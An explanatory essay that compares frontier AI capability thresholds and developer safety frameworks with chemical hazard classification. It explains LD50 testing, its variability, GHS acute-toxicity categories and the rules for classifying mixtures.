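# Grading dangerous AI capabilities by analogy with chemical hazard classification

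## Hazard, exposure and severity, and what a threshold measures

Chemical hazard classification sorts substances by the harm they can do. A manufacturer or regulator gathers test data on a substance and assigns it a hazard class and a category. The class names a kind of harm, such as acute toxicity or cancer, and the category is a grade within that class. Laws then attach duties to the category, such as warning labels or limits on sale.

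Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have published similar safety policies. These policies describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies test their models for these abilities and promise extra safeguards for any model that has them. Legislators have since written their own thresholds into law. Chemical regulators distinguish between a few terms that people discussing AI often conflate, and how useful chemical classification is as a guide for AI depends on those terms.

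### Five terms and a cup of coffee

Caffeine is a poison that most adults take every day. A cup of coffee contains about a tenth of a gram. Swallowing ten grams at once, roughly a tablespoon of the pure powder, can kill an adult, and a few people have died after measuring it wrongly.

The *hazard* of caffeine is the harm it can cause, regardless of who encounters it or where. At worst, it can disrupt the heart's rhythm, and it has that property even in a sealed drum. *Potency* is how little of a substance it takes to produce an effect. Nicotine is more potent than caffeine because a much smaller dose kills. Toxicologists usually measure this kind of potency by the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. *Exposure* is how much contact people have with the hazard. Coffee limits exposure fairly well because a person would have to drink more than twenty litres to take in ten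 grams of caffeine, a limit that doesn't apply to someone adding caffeine powder to a milkshake.

*Severity* is how bad the harm is if it happens. For caffeine, it ranges from a sleepless night to death. *Risk* is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. These meanings are fairly standard, and *AI Hazard Management* (2023) takes much the same ones from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards.

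Caffeine powder and brewed coffee share a hazard but differ enormously in risk, and chemical classification deals only with the hazard. The US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), restricts classification to a chemical's "intrinsic hazardous properties" in its *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*. Dilution matters only because a dilute mixture is classified as a different product. When a mixture has no test data of its own, OSHA normally counts a toxic ingredient only at concentrations of 1% or more, and brewed coffee is about 0.04% caffeine. Classification does not depend on how many people buy the powder or whether they own an accurate scale.

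### The same terms for an AI model

For an AI model, the hazard is what the model can do, such as find and exploit flaws in software or talk a beginner through growing a pathogen. Exposure is who can use the model, with what tools and under what safeguards. One developer may keep a model for its own staff while another lets anyone download an equally capable one, and the hazard is the same even though the exposure differs. Severity is how bad the outcome is. The same skill at finding flaws could let someone deface a shop's website or shut down a hospital.

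How dangerous a model is depends heavily on the tools and equipment available. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI systems that plan and run experiments, notes that an apparently safe model can become dangerous once somebody connects it to unrestricted tools, procurement systems or laboratory equipment. A lack of equipment can also limit what a capable model's users can do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, describes a threshold for models whose guidance would meaningfully cut the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. The Forum adds that information alone may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and can't get the dangerous materials, so it treats this threshold mainly as a cue for further assessment or safeguards.

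Potency has no settled counterpart for AI models. The nearest is probably *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. But uplift depends heavily on the person, whereas a toxicologist can state an LD50 without saying who will swallow the substance. A novice and a trained virologist could gain very different amounts from the same model. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* includes this dependence in its definition of danger. It counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when the skill materially weakens some constraint on a credible pathway to harm, and it says evaluators should measure how much closer the skill brings a particular actor to a specified outcome. That is sensible, but it means that any description of a model's dangerous capabilities already assumes a particular user.

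Safeguards can have their own category or count as part of exposure, but this choice matters less than keeping them out of the hazard. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), for example, divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, where response means the measures that already counteract the risk. A filter that blocks dangerous requests changes who gets help, but the model still has the ability if the filter fails or someone removes it.

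An old debate in AI policy is whether to regulate AI models themselves or the uses people make of them, which is close to asking whether to act on hazard or on exposure. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) describes this debate and criticizes both sides, noting that rules on uses can burden people as much as rules on models, and often more.

### Safety frameworks and three kinds of threshold

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, identifies the parts these policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy names capabilities of concern and commits the developer to evaluations that check whether a model is approaching them. It also commits the developer to safety measures on the deployed product and to protecting the model's weights (the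 numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Both safeguards act on exposure. When a model crosses a threshold based on hazard, the developer restricts who can use it and what they can get out of it, much as a pharmacist locks up the most toxic drugs.

Developers and lawmakers draw such lines in three main ways:

- A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties begin.
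- A *capability threshold* is a described ability which, once a model has it, calls for extra safeguards.
- A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept.

Compute, capability and risk thresholds measure different things. Training compute is only a rough predictor of hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, but that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less. A capability threshold measures hazard. A risk threshold also takes in exposure and severity, which is the argument for having one but also makes it hard to use. Aviation regulators can limit catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have the data, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. The Forum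 reports that capability thresholds have become the most common type in safety frameworks, and regards them as a workable compromise.

The Forum also concedes that a capability threshold used alone can miss how people will use a system after release. It defines such a threshold as a capability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". This definition is slightly awkward because it resembles an intrinsic property in chemistry, yet deciding what is unacceptable requires assumptions about who will use the model and what harm could follow. Those assumptions about exposure and severity affect where the threshold is set, but they are no longer visible once it is stated as something the model can do.

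### What a classification is for

Under the OSHA criteria, a classifier finds the relevant data on a chemical, reviews them to identify its hazards, and then decides whether it counts as hazardous and to what degree. The criteria don't require new tests, and for many hazard classes they leave much to expert judgment. Where human and animal evidence conflict, reliable human data generally take precedence. But even a well-run study of exposed people can miss a rare effect, so a negative result in humans doesn't automatically override a positive result in animals. A single good positive study may justify classification.

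This process ends in a category, which hides most of the uncertainty. On OSHA's scale for swallowed poisons, a substance with an estimated lethal dose of 290 milligrams per kilogram of body weight falls in Category 3, and one at 310 falls in Category 4, though no toxicologist would read much into the difference. Classification has to be somewhat arbitrary to turn uncertain data into a duty that a regulator can announce in advance. A factory manager who receives a drum doesn't have to reargue the toxicology, because the category determines which warning goes on the label.

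AI developers give much the same reason for setting thresholds early. The Frontier Model Forum points out that safeguards for the worst risks can take significant resources and lead time. A company that waits until a model is finished to decide what would worry it will tend to decide ad hoc. By then it also has a product it wants to sell, which makes it harder to commit to a limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises policymakers to start from the outcome they want, and to be ready both to adjust the threshold's value and to replace the metric when it stops tracking that outcome.

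### Earlier comparisons with chemicals

People who write about AI thresholds have mostly used nuclear power, aviation, medicines and biosafety as models, rather than chemicals. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the US regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants to illustrate an approval scheme for frontier AI. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. They report that the US nuclear regulator requires operators to keep the chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. They discuss chemicals under food safety, where they cover pesticide residues and acceptable daily intakes.

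People who borrow a method from another industry can take its name and leave most of the method behind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes this complaint about the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, which AI researchers took from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Engineers develop the argument from the start of design through to decommissioning, but the paper finds that in AI it mostly serves to justify a finished model at release. Anyone borrowing from chemical law could make the same mistake.

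A few people have compared AI regulation with chemical regulation. In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), Leigh Dodds proposed a thought experiment based partly on REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law. REACH requires companies to register the substances they produce or import in large amounts and supply safety data on them, under the principle "no data, no market". Dodds asked what would happen if companies had to register AI systems for uses such as facial recognition, test them by agreed protocols and share the costs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses REACH more narrowly, as a guide to what counts as research under the EU's AI law. REACH distinguishes scientific research, which normally involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at a product.

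*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses US rules on chemicals that are not yet on general sale. A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the largest quantity it will make, the most people it will supply and the most people it will expose. The report uses these limits on exposure as inspiration for company policies on who may use an unreleased AI model and for what, and the analogy is fairly exact.

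The most developed comparison is probably Miranda Bogen's 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* "Forever chemicals" are PFAS, a family of industrial compounds. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont linked low doses to enlarged livers in rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. Bogen focuses on how American regulators handled such disputes. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences*, an interview with a lawyer who has fought PFAS makers for decades, draws a looser lesson from the same history.

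A 1983 National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four stages: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, assessing exposure, and characterising the risk. It separated these from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the risk. Scientists continued to disagree, but they could say which stage they disagreed about. They disagreed particularly about whether very low doses do any harm, where the choice of assumption can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. Bogen sees assessment and management being confused in AI, where outsiders often can't tell how much a developer's choice of test determined in advance that a model would be judged fit for release.

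These writers mostly borrow registration, permits, exemptions and risk assessment. The hazard category, a grade with duties attached, has had much less attention as a model for grading AI capabilities. Some AI benchmarks use chemical categories, but they use them to grade the chemistry. *MolSafeEval* (2026) sorts 68 hazard codes from the Globally Harmonized System, the United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals, into five levels to score molecules that AI models design. *SciHazard* (2026) is more relevant here because it rates scientific queries by how strictly the law already controls the substance or pathogen involved and by the user's apparent intent, from defensive work up to explicit weaponisation. It combines these two ratings into a single severity level. A request to optimise something with both peaceful and harmful uses rates 2 out of 5 if the substance or pathogen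 is in the bottom legal tier and 5 if it is in the top tier.

### Where the comparison may break

A substance has fixed properties, so a sound toxicity test of caffeine from decades ago still describes caffeine from any supplier. A developer can retrain a model in an afternoon. Bogen considers this a weakness of the chemical analogy, because minor tweaks can meaningfully change a model's safety profile and new models keep arriving, while the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite. New tools can also change what a system does even if the model stays the same, which makes hazard somewhat harder to separate from exposure. If a model can break into a network only when it has software for running code, it isn't obvious whether that software is part of what is being tested or part of its surroundings.

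AI models are also easier to copy than chemicals. Tonnage is a usable, if crude, guide to how much of a chemical is in circulation because each tonne takes about as much raw material as the last, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Bommasani and colleagues note that pesticide rules are easier to apply because regulators can confine pesticides geographically, which they can't do with computing technologies. They add that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once these systems are widely used.

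A warning label works because most people who handle a solvent want to avoid being poisoned. But some of the people AI developers worry about want to cause harm, and will look for a way around any safeguard that a capability threshold triggers. Treaties on chemical weapons and laws on controlled drugs are also written with bad intent in mind, and *SciHazard* draws its legal tiers from lists of that sort. However, AI developers setting a capability threshold have to ask something very similar to what a determined poisoner could do, which toxicologists don't ask when they set the categories for acute toxicity.

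## The LD50 test: one number from a dose-response curve

The categories for acute toxicity are ranges of the LD50. J. W. Trevan, a pharmacologist at the Wellcome laboratories in Kent, devised the measure in 1927 to check the strength of drugs. Regulators later adopted it for industrial chemicals, pesticides and household products, and much of the criticism of the measure comes from this change in use.

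### Checking a batch of insulin

In the 1920s, drug makers could not produce pure insulin or digitalis, a heart medicine made from foxgloves. Two bottles with the same label could differ in strength, and the only way to measure a batch was to give it to animals. Trevan did this for Burroughs Wellcome's insulin, and the National Institute for Medical Research tested it again. *John William Trevan. 1887-1956* (Gaddum, 1957) quotes Trevan's account. The Institute rejected some batches that Trevan had passed, which hurt his pride and got him into trouble with the company. He spent several weekends learning statistics from an old encyclopaedia and decided that neither laboratory had done an adequate test.

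Most laboratories at the time reported a "minimal lethal dose". They gave each of several animals a different dose, noted the smallest dose that killed, and assumed that smaller doses would kill no normal animal. Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, showed that this assumption was badly wrong. When he injected cocaine into mice, 0.3 mg per 20 grams of mouse killed none of 20 animals, 0.5 mg killed about 55%, and 0.8 mg killed all 20. The dose certain to kill was nearly four times the dose that killed only an occasional animal, and for dysentery toxin it was about 20 times. Two careful laboratories could therefore report very different minimal lethal doses for the same sample. Trevan proposed dropping the term and instead stating the dose that would kill 50% of a large group, which he abbreviated to LD50.

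The measure then spread well beyond drugs. Price, Stallard and colleagues (2010), in *A statistical evaluation of the effects of gender differences in assessment of acute inhalation toxicity*, report that LD50 tests became a routine requirement under several regulatory regimes, originally with up to 100 animals per substance. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted Test Guideline 401, a standard version of the test for swallowed chemicals. According to the OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001), member countries accept data from tests that follow such guidelines, so a company doesn't have to repeat the work for each government.

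### Fitting the curve

In the classical test, the experimenter divides animals into groups, gives each group a higher dose than the last, and counts the deaths. Plotting the percentage killed against dose gives an S-shaped curve that is flat at low doses, where almost every animal survives, steep in the middle, and flat again at high doses.

The curve's shape comes from differences between animals. Each animal has its own lethal dose on the day of the test, and a given dose kills every animal whose lethal dose is no higher. Bliss (1935) describes the curve as primarily showing how susceptibility varies within a population. For most of Trevan's poisons, the lethal doses were lopsided, with a long tail of hardy animals, but they become roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the dose by the same factor. Trevan plotted plain doses in 1927 but, according to Gaddum,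 had switched to logarithms by the following year.

Toxicologists have usually fitted the integral of the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The logistic formula gives nearly the same curve through the middle and is easier to work by hand:

share killed = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₁₀(dose / LD50)))

When the dose equals the LD50, the logarithm is zero, so the share killed is one half whatever the value of b. The slope, b, measures how sharply deaths rise with dose, and each tenfold increase in dose multiplies the odds of death by e^b.

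It isn't obvious why anyone would pick the midpoint, since nobody wants a safety limit that kills half the population. The reason is mostly statistical. If an experimenter gives 30 mice exactly the LD50, about 15 should die, but Trevan calculated that chance alone could produce anything from 7 to 23 deaths. That is the widest scatter anywhere on the curve. However, the curve is also steepest there, so a large error in the number of deaths translates into a fairly small error in the dose. For a single group of N animals of which a share p should die, the standard error of the estimated log₁₀ dose is approximately

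1 / (b × √(N × p × (1 − p)))

This is smallest when p is 50% and about five times larger when p is 1%. Near its middle, Trevan's cocaine curve has a slope of about 18 on this scale. With 30 mice and a margin of three standard errors, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 15% either way, close to the 12% below and 18% above that he read off his graph. The method fails at the extremes, because if all 30 mice die, the experimenter learns only that the dose was high enough to kill them.

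Trevan thought the best group size was about 30 animals, because accuracy fell very quickly in smaller groups and improved slowly in larger ones. He warned that an experimenter using five mice at each dose could confuse 0.38 mg of cocaine with 0.7 mg.

### Two poisons with the same LD50

Suppose two substances both have an LD50 of 100 mg/kg, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 10. A dose of 10 mg/kg is a tenth of the LD50, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is −1. At this dose, the first substance kills 1 / (1 + e²) of the animals, or about 12%. The second kills 1 / (1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.005%.

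| Dose (mg/kg) | Killed, slope 2 | Killed, slope 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 35% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 65% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99.995% |

If 10,000 people swallowed 10 mg/kg and reacted like the test animals, the first substance would kill about 1,200 of them and the second would probably kill nobody. The dose that kills one in a hundred is 0.5 mg/kg for the first and 35 mg/kg for the second, nearly seventy times as much. A regulator who looks only at the LD50 will still put both in the same category and require the same label. METR's curves for AI models, which relate success to the length of a task, have the same general form, so a single number taken from them can hide the same kind of difference.

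A slope of 10 is realistic, since Trevan's curve for convulsions in mice given insulin works out at about that. A slope of 2 is very shallow and not typical, though the real curve for the dysentery toxin is much flatter than cocaine's.

The low end of either curve also depends on the formula used to fit it. No laboratory tests enough rats to measure a death rate of one in 22,000. A normal curve that matches the steep substance's curve through the middle would put the death rate at 10 mg/kg nearer one in a billion. So even a laboratory that reports both the LD50 and the slope is largely guessing about the effects of small doses.

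### How often a repeat test agrees

Trevan knew that a drug's LD50 could change from one test to the next. The dose of insulin needed to make half his mice convulse once rose by 54%, and he couldn't find the cause. Other researchers' guinea pigs tolerated different amounts of diphtheria toxin in summer and winter. His solution was to test each new batch alongside a standard preparation, on similar animals at the same time. If the mice were hardy that week, both results shifted and the ratio between them stayed about the same. A company testing a new solvent has no standard solvent to compare it with, so it reports only a number of milligrams, which is affected by anything unusual about the rats.

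Early comparisons between laboratories, including one the European Commission organised and published in 1979, covered fewer than 30 chemicals each. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) covered 2,441 chemicals with more than one rat test on record. On average, a repeat test put a chemical in the same hazard category about 60% of the time. Under the United Nations classification system, the tests put 969 of the chemicals in more than one category, and two of those in four categories.

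Agreement was worst for some of the most toxic substances. When one study's result put a chemical in Category 2, the second most toxic, another study's result fell in the same category only 49% of the time, and 33% of the time in the milder Category 3. For Category 5, the mildest, agreement reached 75%. Some studies of the same chemical gave very different LD50s, such as 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg for iridium tetrachloride. The team checked for clerical mistakes, such as milligrams recorded as grams, but many wide gaps remained.

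The 60% figure is probably somewhat pessimistic. To avoid counting one study twice, the team kept only one copy of any identical result for a chemical, and included only chemicals with at least two different results. If three laboratories had each independently found an LD50 above 2,000 mg/kg, their results would have looked like one study copied into three databases. This filtering must therefore have removed some genuine agreement between studies.

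Karmaus and colleagues could not explain the disagreements by the chemicals' structure, physical properties or uses, and concluded that the likely source was the animals or the test procedures. Strain can make a large difference. The LD50 of TCDD, a dioxin, is 10 to 18 micrograms per kilogram in Long Evans rats and more than 7,200 in Wistar Hannover rats. Sex and age usually matter much less, often by a factor of about two, though Price and colleagues found more than tenfold differences between males and females for two of the 56 inhaled substances they analysed.

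### People, survivors and slow poisons

One strain of rat tolerates 400 times as much dioxin as another, so a rat LD50 can't be a precise guide to the dose that kills a person. For example, rats clear formic acid, the toxic product of methanol, much faster than people do, so a dose of methanol that would blind or kill a person may leave most rats alive. Price and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether lethal doses in animals are suitable for assessing human risk, but note that these doses remain the accepted basis for classification.

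The LD50 also does not distinguish between survivors. A rat that recovers by the evening and one that lives with ruined kidneys both count as alive. Laboratories usually watch the animals for 14 days after a single dose, so a cancer that would appear a year later does not affect the result. Experimenters record symptoms and dissect the animals, but the LD50 uses none of these findings. Baß, Günzel and Henschler (1982), in *LD50 versus acute toxicity*, pointed out that a drug will usually have other safety data, whereas the acute test may be the only data for some chemicals. They argued for examining the animals more thoroughly, and thought laboratories could get better information from fewer animals.

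### When a rough number is enough

The best defence of the LD50 is that regulators mostly need a rough ranking. The values that Karmaus and colleagues collected run from 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg, a 500,000-fold range. They estimate that a single LD50 is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 either way, which is easily precise enough to distinguish a potent rat poison from table salt.

The UN categories are also wide, with upper limits typically six to ten times their lower ones, so errors in an LD50 mostly matter near a boundary. The substance at 290 mg/kg in the earlier OSHA example could plausibly have an LD50 anywhere from about 170 to 500 mg/kg, a range that includes the boundary at 300. Testing more animals would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't remove the differences between strains and laboratories, so it is hard to justify killing dozens of rats for an extra digit of precision.

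This defence does little to address the problem of slope, since even a perfectly measured LD50 would not show the slope. Pillai, Katsumi and colleagues (2021), in *John William Trevan's concept of Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, argue that the whole curve describes a poison better than either its midpoint or its slope, and doubt that classification by LD50 alone has much relevance. Their doubt seems too strong for warning labels, but about right for estimating deaths at low doses.

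### Three replacements for Guideline 401

Concern about animal suffering did more than statistical objections to end the classical test. The OECD considered the original Guideline 401 scientifically sound, but admitted that its designers had never truly considered how to avoid unnecessary suffering. In 1987 it cut the requirement from 30 animals to 20. Public pressure continued, and the OECD deleted the guideline, effective 17 December 2002. Governments could still use results from tests begun before then, but no longer had to accept results from new ones.

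Three other tests took its place. All of them involve dosing rodents by mouth, usually female rats, in small steps that depend on what happened to the previous animals. The OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) compares them:

| Test | Animals per step | What the experimenter looks for | Typical total | Typical deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose (420) | 5 | Clear signs of poisoning | 5–7 | 1 | Range for the LD50 |
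| Acute toxic class (423) | 3 | Deaths | 7 | 2–3 | Range for the LD50 |
| Up-and-down (425) | 1 | Death or survival | 6–9 | 2–3 | Estimated LD50 with a confidence interval |

The fixed dose test differs most from Trevan's because it is designed to avoid killing the animals. After testing single animals to find a starting dose, the experimenter gives a group one of four set doses (5, 50, 300 or 2,000 mg/kg). The OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity – Fixed Dose Procedure* (2001) tells the experimenter to look for "evident toxicity", signs clear enough to predict severe suffering or death in most animals at the next dose up. Draft guidance from the UK's national centre for reducing animal experiments, NC3Rs (2022), lists signs such as a hunched posture, lethargy and partly closed eyes. If these appear at 300 mg/kg and no more than one animal dies, the experimenter infers that the LD50 lies between 300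 and 2,000 mg/kg without giving the higher dose.

The acute toxic class test uses the same set doses but counts deaths among three animals at a time. If two or three die, the next group gets a lower dose. If deaths are rare, the experimenter eventually moves to a higher dose. Testing stops once the results indicate a category.

In the up-and-down test, the experimenter doses one animal and usually waits 48 hours. The next animal gets a lower dose if the first dies and a higher dose if it survives, normally by a factor of 3.2. The doses soon cluster around the LD50, where each result is most informative. The test therefore needs few animals, but it is slow for substances that take five days or more to kill.

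According to the OECD, all three tests perform poorly when the dose-response curve is shallow. The two substances from the worked example both have an LD50 of 100 mg/kg and belong in Category 3. Leaving aside the preliminary tests on single animals, suppose a laboratory running the fixed dose test gives five rats 50 mg/kg. If two or more die, the laboratory next tests 5 mg/kg, and the substance will then usually end up in the stricter Category 2. The chance of two or more deaths is about 2% for the substance with the steep curve and 58% for the one with the shallow curve.

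This is technically a misclassification, because the category is supposed to depend on the LD50 alone. But the substance with the shallow curve kills more animals at low doses, so the mistake arguably makes the label more accurate. The OECD's modelling found errors in the same direction. With shallow curves, the fixed dose test tends to be too strict and is almost never too lenient.

The old results are still in use. *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) found that the vast majority of acute oral studies in the EU's registration data followed Guideline 401, and that the up-and-down test was the least common.

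### Tests without animals

Researchers are also trying to estimate acute toxicity without testing on animals. One approach is to measure the concentration that kills cells in a dish. OECD guidance uses this mainly to choose the starting dose for an animal test, so it reduces the number of animals used but doesn't eliminate animal testing. *Development of a tool for measuring uncertainty of acute cytotoxicity results* (2025) covers the uncertainty in these cell results. Another approach is to predict the LD50 from a chemical's structure. CATMoS, an international project, combines many computer models into a consensus prediction of the rat LD50 and the hazard category.

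Developers of these methods usually judge them against the rat test. If two rat tests agree on a category only about 60% of the time, it makes little sense to reject a computer model for failing to match a single rat test 90% of the time. Karmaus and colleagues conclude that the precision of the animal data limits the precision of any method judged against it. A model might still predict the average of many rat tests better than one more rat test would. Showing this requires chemicals that laboratories have tested repeatedly, and most of the repeatedly tested chemicals in the collection had only two or three distinct LD50 values. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature on animal tests and finds only limited research on how much the results vary.

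Progress in replacing live animals has been uneven across kinds of harm. For skin allergy, the OECD has guidelines for laboratory tests that need no live animals, and the page for OECD's *Test No. 401* lists versions dated July 2026. For swallowed poisons, tests on live animals remain standard. *A systematic review of Moringa oleifera seed toxicity and safety* (2026) still describes the preferred method as dosing animals, ideally rats, one at a time.

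## Acute toxicity classes in the Globally Harmonized System

An LD50 means little to a lorry driver or a warehouse worker, so the Globally Harmonized System (GHS) converts it into one of five categories, each with a standard warning.

Countries used to set their own criteria for classifying chemicals. According to the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), a chemical could count as flammable in one country but not in another, so exporters needed large staffs of experts to prepare different labels for the same product. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments asked for a single system, and a UN committee approved the first version in December 2002. Its drafters started from the existing rules of the United States, Canada and the European Union, and from the UN's own rules on transporting dangerous goods. The GHS has legal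 force only where countries write it into their own laws, in whole or in part. Companies mostly classify their own products.

### From a dose to a label

The classifier starts with an acute toxicity estimate (ATE), which is the LD50 if there is one. For inhaled substances, it is the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half the test animals after a four-hour exposure.

| Category | Swallowed (mg/kg) | On the skin (mg/kg) | Vapour (mg per litre of air) | Dust or mist (mg per litre of air) | Symbol and signal word | Warning if swallowed |
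|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 50 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.05 | Skull and crossbones, "Danger" | Fatal |
| 2 | 5–50 | 50–200 | 0.5–2 | 0.05–0.5 | Skull and crossbones, "Danger" | Fatal |
| 3 | 50–300 | 200–1,000 | 2–10 | 0.5–1 | Skull and crossbones, "Danger" | Toxic |
| 4 | 300–2,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 10–20 | 1–5 | Exclamation mark, "Warning" | Harmful |
| 5 | 2,000–5,000 | 2,000–5,000 | Equivalent doses | Equivalent doses | No symbol, "Warning" | May be harmful |

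A value exactly on a limit belongs to the stricter category. Gases have a scale of their own, in parts per million.

If a laboratory exposed its animals for a period other than four hours, the classifier converts the result to a four-hour value. For dusts and mists, the GHS assumes that concentration multiplied by time is constant. A dust that kills half the rats at 0.26 mg per litre over two hours should therefore kill half at 0.13 mg per litre over four hours, which puts it in Category 2. The adjustment for gases and vapours is normally smaller.

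Categories 1 and 2 have the same label, so a buyer can't tell from the label whether the lethal dose is 1 mg/kg or 49 mg/kg. The distinction matters more in transport, where the Category 1 limits originated and help determine the packaging. Category 5 is for substances of fairly low toxicity that might still endanger vulnerable people. The UN discourages animal tests at the high doses this category covers, and a substance can qualify on other evidence, such as any death at a Category 4 dose.

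The supplier's label must also identify the product, give the supplier's contact details and advise on precautions. For workplaces, the supplier provides a safety data sheet, a longer document on the product's hazards and safe handling. Suppliers should update the label and the data sheet promptly when significant new information appears. They may sometimes keep an ingredient's name or concentration secret, but not its hazards.

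### Separate grades for separate harms

Acute toxicity is one of ten classes of health hazard. *Assigning hazard categories*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, lists them, including skin damage, eye damage, allergy, cancer and harm to fertility. The 2023 edition of the GHS also has 17 classes of physical hazard, such as flammability, and two of environmental hazard.

The EU's official classification grades methanol, a common solvent and fuel, separately for each hazard, and doesn't add up or average the grades. Methanol is a Category 2 flammable liquid. It is in Category 3 for acute toxicity by each of the three routes (mouth, skin and lungs), and in Category 1 for organ damage, because it can blind people. Its label has a flame, a skull and crossbones, and a third symbol for serious health hazards.

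Category numbers cannot sensibly be added across hazard classes, because the same number means different things in different classes. FAO's *Assigning hazard categories* shows that Category 2 means "Fatal if swallowed" for acute oral toxicity but "Causes skin irritation" for skin damage. For cancer, the category reflects the strength of the evidence rather than potency. To produce an overall score, someone would have to decide how much fire risk is equivalent to a risk of blindness. GHS drafters faced a milder version of this problem when they argued over whether words for the degree of hazard could be consistent between cancer and flammability. They accepted that a direct comparison might be impossible, but still hoped to convey a similar degree of concern.

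If both "Danger" and "Warning" apply, the label shows only "Danger", and a skull and crossbones replaces the exclamation mark. But the label should include all the hazard statements, the short phrases that describe each harm, unless one repeats another. The signal word reflects only the worst hazard, so a worker has to read the rest of the label to learn about the others.

### Organ damage: seriousness and dose

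Specific target organ toxicity covers much of the harm to surviving animals that the LD50 doesn't measure. It means significant non-lethal damage that the other health classes don't address. It is divided into two classes, one for a single exposure and one for repeated exposure.

The acute toxicity scale grades only the dose, because the harm is always death. For organ damage, the classifier also has to decide whether the effect is serious enough to count. Lasting loss of sight or hearing counts, as does the death of many cells in an organ that can't regenerate. A slight change in body weight or a heavier liver that still works normally does not count.

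The classifier then looks at the dose. For a single dose by mouth in rats, significant damage at up to 300 mg/kg suggests Category 1, and damage between 300 and 2,000 mg/kg suggests Category 2. A third category, for temporary drowsiness and airway irritation, relies mainly on human evidence and has no guideline doses.

For repeated exposure, the EU criteria in reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria for substances* set much lower dose limits, based on a 90-day study in rats. A substance that badly damages the liver at 8 mg/kg a day would normally be in Category 1, and one that does so only at 80 mg/kg a day would normally be in Category 2. The limits for a 28-day study are three times as high because the animals have less time to accumulate damage.

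The classifier has to consider the dose because laboratories design these studies to produce some toxicity at the highest dose, so almost every substance would qualify on effects alone.

These limits are less strict than the ones for acute toxicity. Under the EU criteria, they are not "strict demarcation values". For example, an expert may decide not to classify a substance that causes kidney damage only in male rats of one susceptible strain, even if the damage occurs at a low dose. Good evidence of harm in people overrides the animal results, whatever dose those people received. Methanol's official grades can be explained only by human poisonings, because its LD50 in rats, often given as about 5,600 mg/kg, is too high even for Category 5.

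### Mixtures and dilution

Most products are mixtures, and testing each one on animals would be slow and cruel. If a company has test results for the whole mixture, it must use them for acute toxicity. If not, it may be able to borrow the category of a very similar mixture. Otherwise it calculates an ATE from the ingredients:

100 / ATE(mix) = sum of (concentration of each ingredient in % / ATE of that ingredient)

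The formula assumes that the ingredients' effects add up. At the mixture's lethal dose, each ingredient supplies some fraction of its own lethal dose, and the fractions sum to one. Water, sugar and other ingredients presumed harmless contribute nothing to the sum.

If an ingredient with an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) of 100 mg/kg makes up 10% of a mixture with water, the mixture's ATE is 100 ÷ (10/100), or 1,000 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 4. At 4%, the mixture's ATE is 100 ÷ (4/100), or 2,500 mg/kg.

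| Concentration in water | ATE of the mixture (mg/kg) | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 3 |
| 50% | 200 | 3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4 |
| 4% | 2,500 | 5, or none where a country has not adopted Category 5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | None |

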